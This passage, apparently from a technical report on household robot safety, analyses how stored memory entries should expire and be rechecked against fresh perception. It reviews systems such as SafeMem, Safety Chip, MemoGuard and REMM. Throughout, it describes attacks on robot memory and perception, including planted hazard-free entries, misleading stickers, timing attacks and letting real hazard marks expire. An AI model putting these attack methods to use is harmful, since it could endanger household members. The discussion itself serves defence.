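A provenance record lets a robot check who gave it a permission, but even a genuine permission can outlast its reason. With expiry, an entry stops applying unless someone or something renews it. This requires no sign that the entry is wrong, so it also works on a planted entry that nobody has noticed.

### Four ways for an entry to lapse

With a fixed time limit, the software stores an end time with the entry and ignores the entry after that. Anna could have allowed boxes in the hall for three days while her father was in hospital. Such a limit is simple, but she would have had to guess how long he would be away. If he had come home after two days, the permission would still have been in force.

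With gradual loss of confidence, each entry has a confidence score between 0 and 1 that falls over time. The robot stops relying on the entry when the score drops below a threshold, and a new observation can raise the score again. This suits facts that a camera can check again, such as the location of a mug, but makes less sense for Anna's permission, which is either valid or not.

An entry can also expire when a particular event happens. In a warehouse, permission to enter a loading area might end with the shift, and an object's stored location should expire once somebody moves it. Anna's permission could end when her father comes home. That fits her intention better than a date, but the robot has to learn that he is back.

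Explicit revocation is the most precise form, because Anna withdraws the permission herself. It works only if she remembers to do so and the software enforces the withdrawal. The memory systems in Shen and colleagues' tests often failed to enforce withdrawals.

A permission can have several of these conditions and end when the first one is met. A stored end date also helps if an attacker loads an old copy of the robot's memory, because the copy would still contain the end date even if the permission was withdrawn after the copy was made. This protection fails if the attacker can edit the date or set back the robot's clock.

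### The persistence filter

A designer who lets confidence fall has to decide how fast it should fall. *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments* (Rosen, Mason and Leonard, 2016) uses survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event occurs, to set the rate. Here the event is the disappearance of a feature, which can be an object, a surface or a visual landmark.

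The robot first detects the feature at time 0, and the feature remains for an unknown time T. Let F(t) be the probability, before any further readings, that it has disappeared by time t. The detector misses a feature that is present with probability P_M and reports one that is absent with probability P_F. After N readings Y, the last of them at time t_N, the probability that the feature still exists is

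P(X_t = 1 | Y) = [P(Y | T ≥ t_N) / P(Y)] × (1 − F(t)), for t ≥ t_N

X_t is 1 while the feature exists and 0 afterwards. P(Y | T ≥ t_N) is the probability of the readings if the feature was there throughout, so it contains a factor of 1 − P_M for every detection and P_M for every miss. The denominator covers every time at which the feature could have disappeared:

P(Y) = Σ P(Y | T = t_i) × [F(t_{i+1}) − F(t_i)]

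The sum runs from i = 0 to N, with t_0 = 0 and t_{N+1} = ∞. Each term stands for a disappearance between two readings, after which any detection must be a false alarm.

Between readings, only 1 − F(t) changes. If the feature is equally likely to disappear in any hour, 1 − F(t) equals e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of disappearance, and confidence halves every (ln 2)/λ hours. If both error rates are 0.2, as in an illustration by Rosen and colleagues, a detection raises a confidence of 0.5 to 0.8 and a miss lowers it to 0.2, which weakens the entry without deleting it.

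The rate can also vary over time. Rosen and colleagues describe one that starts high and then drops, because a feature that has lasted for some time is probably part of the building. Another alternates between high and zero, as in an office that closes overnight. A falling rate could help an attacker, because a false entry that survived its early checks would fade very slowly.

The original filter assumes that a feature never comes back after it disappears, which is wrong for objects such as mugs. *Perpetua* (2025) adds "emergence" filters that estimate when a feature will reappear, and *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (2026) extends this approach. *Which Objects Stay?* (2026) presents a memory that learns a survival rate for each object, starting from an estimate based on the object's appearance. It also describes PreSIST, which uses a vision-language model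 to predict how long a particular object will stay, and another system that lowers confidence in objects while they are out of view.

An attacker can also target rates that depend on an object's appearance. If a sticker makes the robot store a heavy cabinet as a cardboard box, the robot may expect the cabinet to be gone within days. The filter estimates only whether a feature is still there, so it would not correct the label "dish soap" on a bottle of drain cleaner that stays under the sink for years.

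### One rate of decay for two kinds of entry

Suppose Anna's robot inspects the bungalow at 10 p.m. It stores the hall as a hazard-free zone and marks a patch of spilled cooking oil on the kitchen floor as a hazard. Both entries start with a confidence of 0.95, which halves every eight hours if the robot makes no new observation (all numbers in this example are invented):

c(t) = 0.95 × 2^(−t/8)

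The robot relies on a hazard-free zone only while that entry's confidence is at least 0.8, and it deletes a hazard entry when its confidence falls below 0.5. An entry's confidence falls to a threshold θ after 8 × log₂(0.95/θ) hours.

The entry for the hall therefore lapses after about 2 hours, around midnight. The robot then has to look at the hall again before relying on it, which takes a little time. The entry for the oil lapses after about 7.4 hours, shortly before 5:30 a.m. Nobody has wiped the floor, but the robot now plans its route as if the kitchen were safe.

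The two thresholds are inconsistent. A robot that requires 80% confidence that a floor is clear accepts at most a 20% chance of a hazard. It should therefore keep the oil in its map until its confidence that the oil is still there falls below 0.2, which takes 18 hours.

A lower threshold only postpones the problem, because the eight-hour half-life is a guess about how soon people clean up. If the family goes away for the weekend, the robot's confidence in the spill falls to about 1.5% after 48 hours, even though all the oil is still on the floor.

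Permissions and prohibitions need different expiry rules. If a permission lapses by mistake, the robot loses an option until it checks or asks, whereas a mistakenly lapsed prohibition lets it do something dangerous that nobody has approved. Time alone is therefore a good enough reason to end a permission, but not a prohibition. An old hazard mark can change to "unknown", prompting the robot to look again while it keeps its distance.

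### Evidence about the same object

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, make a similar argument for restrictions in general. Finishing, cancelling or switching a task doesn't undo what the robot has done to its surroundings, so a restriction should outlive the task in which it arose. It should stay active until evidence about the same object shows the danger has passed, or someone with the authority to change the restriction does so. The evidence can be a new observation, a valid confirmation or a prediction from a trusted physical model. If this evidence is missing or out of date, the robot should keep the restriction and check again or ask.

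In one example, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted before it finishes rinsing the cloth. Later, someone asks it to wipe a light-colored chair. The cloth is folded, so the robot can't tell by looking whether it still has paint in it. A task record that lists the cloth as "cleaned" may only mean that the robot started cleaning it. The robot should finish washing the cloth and inspect it, or use one known to be clean.

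Tsai and colleagues propose that the robot store each restriction with the object it concerns, the evidence for its current status, and the evidence that would end it. The software should retrieve this record even when it doesn't help with the current task. Their paper contains no experiments but outlines a test in which the final scene always looks the same and only the cloth's history differs. Experimenters would measure how much paint ends up on white fabric. They could also add cloths that look alike to see whether the robot applies the restriction to the right one.

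The paper cites two working systems that each do part of this. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, translate rules from English into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For example, their rule against picking up a pie before the fish is in the fridge has roughly the form

¬grabbed(pie) U in(fish, fridge)

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The software joins all the rules with "and" and turns them into an automaton, a diagram of permitted states and transitions. Before each action, it checks whether the action would break a rule. If so, it blocks the action, and the language model receives an explanation and tries again.

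In tests on a physical Spot robot with up to ten rules per task, Safety Chip broke no rules and completed 98% of tasks. A language model with the same rules in its prompt also completed 98% but followed the rules in only 34%. The team gave all the systems access to the objects' states and assumed that experts had verified the translated rules.

The rule for the painted cloth could be ¬wipe_with(cloth) W clean(cloth), where W is a weaker "until" that doesn't require the robot to ever clean the cloth. Safety Chip would enforce the rule reliably, but another component has to determine whether clean(cloth) is true. An attacker who can get clean(cloth) falsely recorded as true can lift the restriction without changing the rule.

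*Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeMem, which keeps a scene graph of objects the robot has seen. SafeMem leaves an object's node in the graph even if the object is missing from the current image. A language model checks each proposed action against the graph. In one simulated task, the robot put a pot on the stove, which hid a paper towel from its camera. The towel was still in the graph, so the robot moved it away before turning on the stove.

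SafeMem completed an average of 59% of tasks safely across four types of hazard. When Li and colleagues removed objects from the graph as soon as they went out of view, the figure fell to 21%, the same as without any graph. These averages come from only 17 tasks. On a physical robot arm, SafeMem completed all ten runs of each of four tasks safely, compared with at most three of ten without the graph. Li and colleagues did not test SafeMem against an attacker or with outdated hazards from earlier tasks.

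SafeMem also uses a form of event-based expiry. When the robot moves an object, the software deletes the object's relations to things that are out of view, because it can no longer infer them. It also adds relations that should follow from the action, such as "in" after the robot puts something into a container. Without these updates, safe success fell to 38%. However, an added relation records the action's intended result, so a failed placement could leave a false relation in the graph until the robot sees the objects again. Tsai and colleagues' proposal would keep attempted actions separate from verified changes.

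### Restrictions that pile up

A robot that keeps every restriction until it has evidence against it will collect many of them. Some will be mistaken, and others will concern spills that somebody wiped up months ago. The robot might eventually have too few permitted routes and actions left to be useful.

Evidence on this drawback is limited. In Wu and colleagues' test with a library of 93 rules, only about 40% of the rules the system selected for a task applied. In another test, the library grew over five stages of ten scenes each. The final plan passed both the automatic inspection and a human check in 30%, 40%, 20%, 20% and 50% of scenes in the successive stages. These figures show no clear harm from a growing library, but the stages were small and differed in difficulty, and the system was also learning to select rules better.

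SafeMem completed 82% of tasks that contained no hazards, compared with 76% for the basic planner, so remembering objects did not make it noticeably overcautious. Wrong rules did more harm in Yang and colleagues' simulated test of moving between rooms, where Safety Chip completed 98% of tasks when experts had verified the translated rules and 76% when they had not. The team attributes the drop to mistranslated rules.

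An attacker could make this worse by adding restrictions on purpose. Yang and colleagues ran three tests in which a rule contradicted the task, and Safety Chip correctly aborted each time. Because Safety Chip combines its rules into a single formula, a planted rule that contradicts an existing one could block every task. Suppose Anna requires every task to end with the robot at its charger, and an attacker adds a rule that it must never go there. No plan can satisfy both rules, so the software would reject even a plan for fetching a mug. The human check in Yang and colleagues' design makes it harder to plant such a rule, but a person who reads the formulas one at a time might miss the contradiction.

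SafeMem avoids deadlock by sometimes ignoring its own warnings. The planner follows each warning with probability η, which Li and colleagues set to 0.8 in their main tests. SafeMem violated safety in 6 of 17 tasks with this setting and in 3 of 17 when it followed every warning. If the planner proposed five dangerous actions in a row and the software chose independently each time, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. When safety matters more, the researchers recommend a mechanism that halts the robot instead.

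The objection justifies making restrictions easy to review but not deleting them after a fixed time, since a missing restriction is usually more dangerous than a false one. If a visitor warns that the landing is slippery, the robot could ask Anna about it when the time limit is reached and keep the restriction in force until she answers. An attacker could try to flood her with questions, so the robot should group them by source to let her reject all of one visitor's restrictions at once.

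If Anna's father has fallen in the bathroom and a planted restriction keeps the robot out, he or Anna must be able to override it without waiting for a review. Tsai and colleagues want such exceptions to be narrow, so that permission to enter one room does not weaken unrelated protections.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, propose that a vehicle or robot give priority to keeping memories of failures, near misses and successful recoveries, each stored with its confidence, provenance and time. When sensors, rules or operating conditions change, the system could recheck a memory, give it less weight or forget it. They have not tested this proposal. For prohibitions, rechecking would be safer than forgetting.

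### What expiry does to a planted entry

Expiry limits how long a false permission can cause harm. Suppose an attacker has marked the landing at the top of the cellar stairs as a hazard-free zone, and the robot passes there once a day on average, at random times. The probability that it passes at least once within L days is

1 − e^(−L)

The robot has about an 8% chance of passing before the false entry lapses if the limit is two hours, and is almost certain to pass if it is two weeks. The main advantage of a short limit over revocation is that it helps even if nobody discovers the attack.

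Expiry doesn't protect against a false entry if the robot keeps renewing it, as it may do while a misleading sticker stays in the room. The persistence filter treats detector errors as independent, so with missed-detection and false-alarm rates both at 0.2, three detections of the same sticker would raise a confidence of 0.5 to about 0.98. A designer could require a different kind of evidence for renewal than for the original entry. Using an entry shouldn't renew it either, or a false permission would last longer the more often the robot relied on it.

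An entry can also do its damage before it expires. Household tasks follow routines, so a visitor who knows that the robot carries laundry past the landing at six o'clock can plant the entry at half past five. A two-hour limit would remove it too late.

If true hazard marks also expire, an attacker doesn't have to plant anything. In the oil example, the attacker could close the kitchen door for the night so that the robot doesn't see the spill again, and the hazard mark would expire after 7.4 hours. A later investigation would find no false entry in the provenance records. If the robot required evidence before clearing a hazard, the attacker couldn't just wait and would have to supply false evidence, for instance by swapping the painted cloth for a clean one that looks the same, then putting the painted one back after the robot's inspection.

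## Checking stored entries against fresh perception

A robot can look again before relying on a stored entry, instead of waiting for the entry to expire. How much this helps depends on when the robot looks and whether the new observation can be wrong for the same reason as the old one. Several systems from 2026 revise their memory when new evidence contradicts it. They did well in tests with ordinary changes and mistakes, but none of those tests included an attacker.

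### Where a check can sit

Suppose the robot's classifier labels an object on Anna's kitchen table "mug". The software can check the label before writing it to the scene graph, for example by waiting for views from other angles. This keeps a false entry out of the store and takes little extra work, because the robot is already looking at the table. It won't catch an entry that goes stale later or one that an attacker edits directly in the robot's files.

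A check on reading happens when the planner retrieves an entry for a task. It can detect changes made since the robot stored the entry, including direct edits. But if the robot is too far away to see what the entry describes, it can compare the entry only with information it already has, such as other entries, a stored image or its battery level. Sun and Zhang's audit of stale map entries was a check on reading, and it worked well partly because the player always had a description of the whole grid.

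The robot's last chance to check a stored entry is just before an action it cannot undo, such as pouring a liquid into the child's cup. The robot is now close to the object and can collect better evidence than it could from another room. Checking this late also leaves little time for anything to change, or for an attacker to swap the object, before the robot acts.

The robot has to start this last check early enough to act on the result. If a vision-language model takes four seconds to answer, roughly the response time in Ravichandran and colleagues' system, a robot driving at 0.35 metres per second covers 1.4 metres before the answer arrives. If the robot starts checking the landing when it is one metre from the cellar stairs, it would reach them too early to use the result unless it stops and waits.

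### Three proposals from the sticker study

Iranmanesh and Liu used stickers to make a simulated robot pick up the wrong object in 40 of 59 episodes. They propose three checks but tested none of them. Their results and some newer measurements allow a rough prediction of how well each check would work.

One proposal is to store a label only after the robot has confirmed it from several angles or distances. This would prevent errors caused by a single unlucky image. Some of the stickers in the successful attacks may have been readable from only one direction, and this check could have stopped those attacks. But a sticker facing the robot's route stays readable for much of the approach, and the classifier gets the same misleading word from every readable view.

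Suppose a sticker has a 0.6 chance of misleading the classifier in any one view, and the robot stores the label only if three views agree (the numbers are invented). The probability that all three views are wrong is 0.6³ = 0.216 if the errors are independent, but it remains 0.6 if they are fully correlated, so the two extra views provide no protection.

Real views probably fall somewhere in between. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) treats each detector response as either independent of the earlier ones or correlated with them, with some probability of each. In a simplified version, each new view repeats the previous result with probability ρ and otherwise errs with probability p, as if it were the only view. Then

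P(all three views err) = p × (ρ + (1 − ρ)p)²

Shrote and colleagues measured how often repeated checks agree on their Spot robot. They chose eight viewpoints from which a person could see the target in the camera image, and drove the robot away and back six times for each. Consecutive checks from the same viewpoint gave the same result 90.0% of the time, whereas independent checks would be expected to agree 50.3% of the time. In the simplified model, this corresponds to a ρ of about 0.8. With p = 0.6, the chance that all three views err is then about 0.51, so three views are only slightly better than one.

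That figure may be too pessimistic for views from different angles, because the robot returned to within 15 centimetres of the same spot each time. The errors were also failures to detect objects that were there, whereas a sticker makes the robot detect an object that is not there. But even when the researchers counted only observations at least 50 centimetres or 20 degrees apart, the software wrongly gave up on a correct memory in 18 of 48 cases, all involving the same blue office chair.

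If each view has a 0.6 chance of error, a majority vote among three independent views will be wrong with probability 0.648, which is worse than a single view. Requiring all three to agree avoids this problem but rejects more true labels. A real mug that the classifier recognizes in 90% of independent views would pass only 73% of the time.

*Embodied Active Defense* (2024) and its successor *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) also let an agent defend against adversarial patches by moving to get more views. Moving may help more against a pattern that works only from certain angles than against a printed word, which can be read from many angles.

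Iranmanesh and Liu also propose running text recognition on each outlined piece of the image. If the software found high-contrast print, it would treat the label as untrusted and validate it another way before writing it to the map. Of the three proposals, this one addresses the cause of the error most directly. It might also have flagged the three knives that the robot picked up, since part of a sticker was visible behind each one.

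Many things in a kitchen have text on them, though, including cereal boxes, spice jars and the bottle of drain cleaner, and the text is often the best evidence of what is inside. A robot that distrusted every object with text on it would have to validate most of Anna's pantry. Simple text recognition might also miss handwriting that the classifier can still read. Iranmanesh and Liu cite a benchmark in which handwritten words lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 percentage points.

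The proposal doesn't specify how to validate a flagged label. One untested option is to blank out the text and classify the image again. A sticker with the word "mug" would then look like blank paper, and the robot would have no reason to store a mug. A bottle of drain cleaner falsely labeled "dish soap" would be classified as just a bottle, which would at least show that the label was the only evidence of its contents.

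The remaining proposal is to run the classifier on a new image just before the robot grasps the object. This would protect well against stale entries, because it would reveal that somebody had moved the mug. In the sticker experiment, however, the sticker was still in view at the grasp, and the researchers report that it scored about as high as a real target. The classifier would therefore probably repeat its mistake, perhaps with more confidence, since print is easier to read up close.

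The new image would be most likely to help in the three knife cases, where a closer view might no longer include the sticker. Even if it had corrected all three, 37 of the 59 attacks (about 63%, instead of 68%) would still have succeeded.

### A check that fails for different reasons

Let A be the event that the original label is wrong, and B the event that the check wrongly accepts it. The chance that a false label gets through is

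P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The last factor is how often the check errs when the original label is already wrong. A model's general accuracy is a poor guide to this rate, because a second classifier might correctly label 95% of ordinary household objects and still misread nearly every sticker.

Suppose again that P(A) = 0.6. If the robot repeats the same classification and makes the same mistake 95% of the time, a false label gets through with probability 0.57. If the robot measures the object's shape instead, and mistakes a flat sticker for a mug 5% of the time, the probability falls to 0.03. These invented error rates illustrate why the second check should rely on different evidence, such as shape, depth, another kind of sensor or a person.

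The robot in the sticker study already had the models for one such check. Its software could compare CLIP's label with the one from DETIC, the detector unaffected by printed words, and hold back the entry if the labels disagree. This would need almost no extra computation, though the two models might also disagree about many harmless objects. Switching from CLIP to a similar model would probably help less. Iranmanesh and Liu note that SigLIP, which many newer robot models use, is also vulnerable to printed text.

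Shrote and colleagues tried to improve the same model's answers by changing its input. Paraphrasing the request corrected none of the 18 cases in which the software had given up on the blue chair. They also showed the model an earlier, verified picture of the target beside the current one. The model accepted none of the 12 comparisons with the target present and none of the 12 with it removed, so its answers did not indicate whether the target was there.

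Asking for a broader category worked better in a separate set of images, recovering 11 of 21 missed objects. But with the request "find the chair", the model also accepted a different chair. Broader requests can therefore reduce missed objects but increase false matches, which an attacker could exploit.

Which check is suitable depends on the entry. The table is based on how the sensors work, not on experiments with planted entries.

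| False entry | Check that may repeat the error | Check that fails for different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker stored as a mug | The same classifier with a new image | Depth measurements of the object's shape |
| Drain cleaner stored as dish soap | Any camera that reads the false label | Asking Anna |
| The landing stored as ordinary floor | A safety filter that uses the same map | A downward-facing drop sensor |
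| A withdrawn permission stored as valid | A new image of the hall | Asking Anna, or a protected record of her withdrawal |

An attacker who knows about the depth check could put the "mug" sticker on something shaped like a mug. The robot would then bring Anna the wrong container, so even a good second check only limits which objects the attacker can use.

### Checking a remembered action before reusing it

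Bhattacharjya, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *MemoGuard*, describe a check on reading for robots that inspect corridors while they are out of contact with their operators. The robot stores what it did in earlier situations and can repeat an action when a similar situation comes up. Before it does, the software checks three conditions: whether the route and viewpoint still exist, whether the battery will last, and how often the action worked before. The battery condition is

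b − C ≥ B_safe

where b is the current charge, C the estimated cost of the action and B_safe a reserve, which the team set at 25. For past outcomes, the software divides the number of successes by the total number of attempts and compares the result with a threshold. If any condition fails, a small language model on the robot chooses an action instead.

The team tested this in a simulator with three corridor layouts and a memory bank of 11,558 past actions. They created "memory traps" by blocking a route, reducing the starting charge by 15% or removing an alternative viewpoint. Every mission remained possible after the change. A mission succeeded if the robot inspected its target, kept its battery reserve and ended at a safe location.

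| Policy | Missions completed | Runs that ended below the battery reserve | Fallback calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the most similar memory | 32.6% | 67.4% | 0 |
| Reuse it only if it is similar enough | 32.7% | 67.1% | 0.53 |
| Always ask the language model | 83.5% | 16.5% | 18.58 |
| MemoGuard | 84.2% | 15.8% | 14.60 |

Requiring greater similarity hardly helped, because the dangerous memories closely resembled the current situation. An attacker could design a false entry to resemble it too. In most rows, the first two percentages add up to 100, so nearly every failed mission used up the reserve. The two columns are therefore not separate evidence of success.

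MemoGuard was about as safe as asking the language model every time, and its main advantage was that it made 21.4% fewer calls. It did worst in the runs with reduced charge, where 20.1% still ended below the reserve, compared with 13.0% when a route was blocked. Bhattacharjya and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to estimate how much charge an action will use.

In these tests, the world changed and the software compared old memories with accurate information about the new state. A poisoned map would undermine that comparison. If an attacker had marked the landing as safe floor, all three conditions would still hold: the route past the cellar stairs would exist, the battery would last, and the robot might have taken that route successfully before, when the hazard was correctly marked.

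### Replacing parts of a map

*HoloAgent-0* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for several kinds of robot that updates its map during operation. When a new observation arrives, the software first locates the robot in the stored map. It then removes or refreshes points and voxels that conflict with the new depth and color readings, adds newly seen surfaces, and matches the objects in view with stored ones. Finally, it updates only the affected part of the scene graph.

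The system also checks stored entries when it reads them. Before the robot drives to a remembered object, a vision-language model examines the stored views of likely locations. If the model does not confirm the object, the robot turns to look around and tries again.

In simulated object searches, HoloAgent-0 reached the target in 82.6% of episodes. FSR-VLN, an earlier system with a similar memory, reached it in 80.8% with slow visual reasoning and in 72.1% with fast matching alone, which suggests that the visual check is useful. In real apartments, HoloAgent-0 got within one metre of the target in 97.70% of trials, compared with 91.95% for FSR-VLN. But Zhou and colleagues show the map update only in pictures and do not measure how often it removes a false entry or deletes a true one.

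*SPARK* (Kurdydyk, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions for deleting objects. Its software looks for doubtful regions in a stored map, such as places with implausible labels or few observations, and sends the robot back to them. Failing to see an object again is not enough to remove it. The software must already have flagged the object as implausible, and the robot must then have a clear view of the location without detecting that kind of object.

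On four simulated outdoor maps, one round of revisits raised the average score on a fixed set of questions from 0.306 to 0.531. Some improvement was expected because the first pass used deliberately bad camera angles and the revisits used good ones. Deletion contributed little to the improvement. In one of the two test conditions, only adding the new observations raised the score by 0.296, compared with 0.295 for the full method, although the full method stored fewer objects. The gain was also similar whether the revisits were targeted at chosen regions (0.154) or untargeted (0.147).

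The software also missed 12 of the 60 poorly covered regions. Such misses matter more under attack, because an attacker can choose an entry that looks plausible. Dish soap is expected under a sink, so nothing about the false label would prompt the software to flag it. If a later image correctly showed drain cleaner, SPARK's rules would add it as another object and keep the dish soap, because the two have different categories.

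### Withdrawing conclusions along with a fact

Correcting one entry may leave false conclusions behind. Senthilkumaran, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *REMM*, built a memory for a robot arm that withdraws those conclusions too. For example, if a block is in a bowl and the bowl is on a tray, the software concludes that the block is on the tray:

inside(block, bowl) and at(bowl, tray) ⇒ at(block, tray)

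The software links its conclusion about a block's location to two stored facts, that the block is in a bowl and where the bowl is. If somebody takes the block out, the software withdraws the first fact, the conclusion, and the record that the robot had finished moving the block. The bowl's location remains valid. The software then schedules a repair, such as picking up the block again, and keeps a permanent log of everything it had accepted before.

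The software accepts a visual change only if it has identified the objects, its confidence is at least 0.8, and two separate observations agree. It never withdraws a fact solely because it failed to detect an object. Both rules protect against brief errors, but two images of the same sticker could count as agreeing observations.

In 51 trials on a physical robot, Senthilkumaran and colleagues compared REMM with an adapted version of another memory system and with the robot's control model without added memory. In tasks where a person disturbed objects during transport, REMM's average progress was 91%, compared with 57% for the best alternative. In tasks that required remembering a sequence, REMM averaged 70% and the best alternative 43%. Across all tasks, REMM fully completed 10 of 17 trials, the other memory system completed 2 of 16, and the control model alone completed none of 18.

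People helped the robot in at least four of the REMM trials, including two of the ten full completions. The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of the stored links, because the systems differed in other ways, including how they checked their results. Rechecking every completed goal when needed might work just as well.

People physically moved the objects in these trials, but an attacker might only fake a change. If the robot accepted a false observation that the block had left the bowl, it would withdraw several true conclusions at once and start an unnecessary repair. REMM also makes corrections only between actions, once the robot has stopped, so it would not interrupt a dangerous movement already under way.

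### When the robot sees nothing

Fresh perception cannot correct an entry about a place the robot never visits. SPARK leaves such entries unchanged, and an attacker could target one for that reason. A designer could schedule inspections of rarely visited places where a false entry would be dangerous. In Anna's house, the robot should inspect the landing more often than the table, even though mugs move far more often than stairs, because a false entry about the stairs would be more dangerous.

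Even when a robot looks in the right place, failing to detect an object may be weak evidence that the object is gone. Shrote and colleagues' verifier missed a blue office chair in 10 of the 15 images in which a person could see it, but detected an orange traffic cone in all 16 of its images. The robot checked for the chair six times from each of three viewpoints and never detected it. The results were the same after the researchers removed the chair, so no rule that used only these results could have told whether it was there.

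Waiting for more misses before rejecting a memory did not give a good rule either. Across eight viewpoints, a rule that rejected a memory after one to three misses kept only three of the eight correct memories, and a rule that waited for six misses kept five. Both rules rejected all eight memories of objects the researchers had removed.

Shrote and colleagues therefore reduce a memory's influence without deleting it. After one failed check, the robot stops using the remembered location as a direct destination and searches elsewhere. A second failure from a clearly different viewpoint makes the memory dormant, and a later detection can restore it. This works well for the location of a mug, where a mistake only wastes search time. The same rule would be dangerous for a hazard, because failing to detect the oil on the kitchen floor would allow the robot to drive through it.

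A robot also cannot confirm most permissions with its camera, but it can sometimes check the circumstances they depend on. If Anna allowed boxes in the hall only while her father was away, and the robot sees a walking frame outside his bedroom, it has reason to ask whether the permission still holds. Not seeing the frame doesn't show that he is still away, since he may have it beside his bed.

### What looking costs

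Each check takes time and energy. Bhattacharjya and colleagues found that one language model call on a small computer took 0.922 seconds and used 9.288 joules. At one call per entry, validating 200 entries would take about three minutes, plus the time to drive to each object. Larger memory systems can be slower. *Spatial Memory by Agents, for Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average times of about 6 to 26 seconds per query to a robot's spatial memory, even on a powerful server processor.

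The same study found that robots can be bad at the final confirmation. With the best memory tested, a simulated robot failed to reach its target in 25 of 60 navigation trials. In 20 of those failures, it declared too early that it had found the target.

A designer who wants to limit the cost might check an entry only if

p × H > c

where p is the probability that the entry is wrong, H the harm it would then cause, and c the cost of checking. This works for accidental errors, but an attacker can target entries for which p looks small. For entries with a large H, the robot should therefore check even if they have never been wrong before. It could also vary the time of its inspections, so that a visitor can't plan around them.

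### When the fresh view is the false one

New evidence can be wrong too. If a robot has correctly stored the bottle under the sink as "drain cleaner" and someone puts a false "dish soap" label on it, a system that always overwrites stored entries with the latest observation will replace a true entry with a false one. HoloAgent-0 refreshes whatever conflicts with new readings, so it could make this error, although Zhou and colleagues did not test for it.

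Suppose a stored entry is wrong with probability q and a fresh observation with probability r, and the errors are independent. If there are only two possible labels, a disagreement means that exactly one of them is wrong. The probability that it is the stored one is

q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + r(1 − q)]

If 2% of stored entries and 10% of fresh observations are wrong, the stored entry is the wrong one in about 16% of disagreements. A robot that always accepted the new label would therefore be wrong in the other 84%. For an object that people often move, the stored entry would be much more likely to be wrong, and the new observation would usually be the better guess. Under attack, neither error rate is reliable, because the attacker chooses where the errors occur.

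When a stored entry and fresh perception disagree, the robot should therefore get a different kind of evidence and follow the more cautious version until it has some. If either the map or the camera indicates a drop at the landing, the robot should slow down or stop. If one label is "drain cleaner" and the other "dish soap", it should leave the bottle alone and ask Anna. Keeping the old entry in a log, as REMM does, also makes a mistaken correction easier to undo. Once Anna has found the false label, the robot can restore "drain cleaner" from the log.
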